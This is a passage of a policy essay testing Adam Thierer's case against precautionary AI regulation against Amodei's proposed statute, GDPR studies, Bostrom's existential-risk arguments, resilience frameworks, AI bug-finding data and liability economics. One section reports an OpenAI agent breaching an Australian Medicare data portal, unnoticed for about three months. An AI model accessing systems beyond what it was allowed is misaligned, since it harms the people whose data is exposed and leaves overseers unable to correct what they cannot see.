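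In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a statute with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Thierer made much the same argument in 2023.

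Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had drawn the same charge.

The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But not everyone who shares the suspicion concludes that government should stay out. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks having no rules would be foolish and opposes leaving them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank inspectors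 are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Anthropic's voluntary monitoring lacks this backing.

Regulatory capture is also more likely under some parts of the plan than others. Audits would cost Anthropic little relative to its revenue but could burden a small competitor. A waiting period for much stronger models would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up.

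Thierer's likely view of the plan has to be inferred from his earlier work. He might accept published risk assessments, since he told Congress in 2025 that new transparency requirements might be necessary. He would very likely oppose a power to block training, which is a form of prior approval, and ask what measurement would trigger it. His warning about years-long environmental reviews would apply less to a wait of 60 to 90 days, unless officials kept extending it.

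### What regulation has cost

Thierer told the House subcommittee that heavy regulation had "devastated the European digital economy". He cited newspaper articles comparing Europe's technology industry with America's. Europe's industry is much smaller, but the comparison can't separate regulation from other causes, such as scarcer venture capital and a market divided by language.

Economists have studied the narrower question of how the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, affected technology markets after it took effect in 2018. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their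 use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent in the week after enforcement began. The websites tended to drop smaller vendors, which made the market more concentrated, but these changes had faded by the end of 2018.

This does support Thierer. The law was costly, and for a while it favoured large firms, as he would predict. But it applied to almost every business that handled personal data, including tiny ones, and a rule for a handful of frontier developers would spread its costs very differently.

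Several of his other figures are forecasts. Thierer cited the costs of Colorado's AI law after the state had postponed it and before anyone had to comply. The $10.3 trillion in his essay with Thielman is projected spending on AI infrastructure. A pause would stop some of that spending, but investors would put part of the money to other uses, so the figure is not the cost of a pause.

Thierer also argues by analogy in his June 2023 study, quoting the writer J. Storrs Hall, who says that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. But a nuclear plant is a huge construction project, and its price depends on much besides safety rules. Aviation is an awkward example for Thierer because airliners need approval before they carry passengers and are now extremely safe. Certification may well have delayed better aircraft, but a fair account would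 also include the crashes it prevented.

China has the closest thing to a direct test of prior approval for AI. Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to complete a security assessment and a registration for many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Officials use the process largely to control political content, so it isn't the safety review that Western advocates want. Chinese companies have still built some of the world's best open models under it, though nobody knows how much faster they would have moved without it.

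## The case for acting before harm, and what the evidence shows

People must survive an error to learn from it, and Thierer expects that they usually will. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues that people may not survive errors with some technologies. Thierer takes this argument seriously and credits Bostrom with the most important work on existential risk from AI.

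### Risks that leave no second trial

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He contrasts these risks with disasters that humanity as a whole can endure, such as world wars, Chernobyl and influenza, which people learned to manage by living through them. His list of such disasters also includes AIDS, Wildavsky's example of a danger nobody could have prepared for. After an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so somebody has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

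One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent AI with a badly chosen goal. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom also thinks that markets may provide too little protection against such risks, because protection benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. That is a problem for Thierer, who relies on customers, insurers and competitors to reward safety. Bostrom doesn't ask innovators to prove that their products are harmless, so Thierer's point that nobody can prove a negative doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. Bostrom says in a footnote that strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as those about the burden of proof, "can easily become unreasonably simplistic".

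Small yearly risks add up. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is 1 percent each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. Halving the yearly risk would cut that to about 22 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

By the same arithmetic, a good record is only weak evidence of safety. Thierer recalls that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted the end of human life within the century unless the world united under a single government. No such government emerged, and the catastrophe never came. But Bostrom mentions a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If Kennedy was roughly right, luck played a large part in avoiding catastrophe. Someone who at first considers a 1 percent yearly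 risk and no risk at all equally likely should, after 50 safe years, still give the 1 percent risk a probability of about 38 percent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and we cannot un-invent a technology once it has been drawn.

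He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In his hypothetical, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and metal, and a few people in any large population would use the bomb even if they were certain to be caught.

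Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

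This challenge to Thierer differs from the one in 2002 because humanity could survive a disaster of that size and learn from it. But resilience also requires a workable remedy. In the story of the easy bomb, everyone understands the danger after the first city is destroyed, yet there may be no defence to build.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that general protection would require both strong global governance and policing effective enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He doubts that waiting until a dangerous invention appears would work, because treaties and monitoring systems take years to build and the invention might arrive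 with little warning.

### Thierer's answer

In his June 2023 study, Thierer replied to Bostrom that even if trial and error is the wrong approach to some risks, it doesn't follow that precaution should be the default. He pointed out that Bostrom himself thinks an end to all invention would be an existential catastrophe.

Besides the danger of tyranny, Thierer sees practical problems with worldwide surveillance. Nobody has said who would pay for it or run it, and it could never cover every place where people do risky research. Since beneficial and harmful research rely on much the same science, officials would have to watch both. Scientists who feared losing trade secrets might abandon useful work. Losing that work would undermine another of Bostrom's recommendations, "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Thierer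 concludes that blocking innovation creates existential risks, because it deprives society of technologies that could have reduced existing risks.

Thierer is right that the risks of precaution count as well as the risks of AI. Suppose a global regime cut the yearly risk in the earlier example from 1 percent to half a percent, but added half a percent through the chance of permanent tyranny or a cure that never arrived. The chance of getting through 50 years would still be about 60 percent. But Thierer doesn't estimate either risk, so he shows only that precaution could fail in this way.

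Thierer also makes Bostrom sound more certain than he is, writing that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be worth the sacrifice to save humanity. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom describes how despots could exploit surveillance and how a bad ideology could capture a world government, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He also suggests much narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories or having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else.

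Thierer accepts some precaution against catastrophic harm. He says three of Bostrom's milder ideas might have merit for killer robots: restricting access to key materials, deterring likely wrongdoers, and assessing risks more carefully. It is hard to see why an AI model that could do similar damage should be treated differently in principle. Thierer can still say the danger is too speculative, but he gives no figure for how likely a catastrophe must be before society acts. His objection to mass surveillance also doesn't apply to a required safety test for frontier models, which would mean watching a few companies rather than every scientist.

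### Resilience that governments have to build

Some writers share Thierer's doubts about controlling AI but expect much more from government. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out their view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

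Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule such interventions out, but they want better reasons for them. They also think that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation would delay their spread by only a few months, because freely downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. A government that kept trying would need ever tighter control over what people may publish.

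They would direct the effort at society's defences. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies need help testing their systems. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials, to guard against biological attacks. Government would have to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies, set up early warning systems, and get information quickly to the people who need it.

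This is a much larger role than Thierer gives it. Some of the measures are also precautions, since a laboratory supplier that must screen its customers is restricted before any attack. Kapoor and Narayanan would mostly move the burden away from AI companies and closer to where the harm would occur. They admit that the US government is bad at this work and has done little so far, even where people who disagree about AI want the same things. If resilience depends on competent government, then government incompetence isn't a sufficient reason to oppose limits on AI.

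*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for both resilience and limits on AI capabilities. It separates measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the damage once those capabilities have spread. It calls the second kind adaptation, a broader use of the word than Thierer's because it covers new laws as well as learning and social norms.

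In their framework, a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Society can intervene at each of the last three steps. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to spot such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't tell which to trust (remedy).

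Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on capabilities to weaken as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. This supports Thierer's doubts about lasting control. But Bernardi and colleagues also want developers to let outsiders help test frontier models before release, and to release them in stages so that others have time to prepare. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be irreversible.

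*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the same framework, uses road safety as its historical example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and awareness campaigns helped, as did speed limits and drink-driving laws. People adapted to the car partly by regulating it, and only after many years of rising deaths.

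### Does defence keep pace?

Cybersecurity is the best test so far, because attackers and defenders both use AI and several organisations count the results. The history partly supports Thierer. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from the tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The transition still caused some harm, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

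The number of known flaws has since risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws, and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

A steady share still means more exploited flaws when the total number of flaws grows. If that share applies to both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026, with weeks of the year still to go. Google's much narrower count also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

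A flaw exists whether or not anyone finds it, and defenders can fix the ones they know about. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before.

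Repair is the bottleneck in securing software. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

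Dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings would exaggerate the failure, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone who could fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review by VulnCheck, which found that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of what they received. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, so large companies may be coping much better than volunteers.

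Anthropic has too few people to check all the possible software flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service offers free scans to open-source projects that want them. VulnCheck complains that this shifts the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

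Thierer's R Street colleagues argue for wider access to defensive AI, and Anthropic has moved in that direction. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company reorganised access to its security models into three tiers in October. Wider access would help a hospital that has technicians but no good tools, but it would do much less for a volunteer maintainer who already has hundreds of unread bug reports. Unless AI can also write patches that maintainers trust, somebody has to pay people to review and install fixes, and software users have little reason to pay when others will benefit for free.

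Glasswing is a good example of the defensive innovation Thierer favours, but it also involved precaution, because Anthropic chose who could use the model and gave defenders a head start. No regulator ordered this, which fits Thierer's preference for voluntary action. It worked only because Anthropic was willing to restrict the model, and a less careful competitor could have released a similar one to everybody.

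### Does anyone see the harm in time?

People can't correct a harm they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

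Thierer could reasonably say that this was a survivable error, the kind society learns from. But for roughly three months the government couldn't investigate the breach, check its other systems for the same weakness or warn anybody else. AI companies can release a new model in less time. One incident doesn't show how common such delays are, and undetected breaches won't appear in any count.

A duty to report serious incidents promptly would help. It should be easier for Thierer to accept than a licensing requirement, because developers could still release products without permission. Bernardi and colleagues recommend reporting systems and whistleblower protection.

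Reporting works best for sudden events such as breaches. AI's role in other harms is often "indirect, diffuse and unpredictable", as Bernardi and colleagues put it, and harder to trace than the effects of smoking. Even with smoking, societies took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

### What liability can deter

Thierer counts on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. That threat works well when victims can show who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay.

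Liability works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets sells a product that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a court can take no more than $10 billion, so the company's expected loss is only $100 million. The company therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the risk, although removing it would be worth $1 billion to society.

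Harms that are hard to trace weaken the incentive further. If victims could identify the company in only one case out of five, its expected loss would fall to $20 million. Courts can sometimes make up for this by awarding larger damages when the company is identified, but a company that has already run out of money can't pay them. If an unknown attacker uses a model that anyone can download, the victim may never find out which model it was.

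The largest AI companies could pay for a great deal of damage, so liability should influence them more than it influences start-ups. Yet start-ups are the companies Thierer most wants to protect from the cost of complying with rules in advance. Liability is also weak after a near miss, because a breach with minor effects leads to small damages even when it reveals a serious danger.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. The same law limits their total liability. Insurers would find frontier AI harder to price, since they have little experience of large losses from it. Congress would also have to impose the requirement before an accident, which makes it a form of anticipatory regulation. Neither insurance nor the courts could compensate anyone for the kind of disaster Bostrom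 described in 2002.
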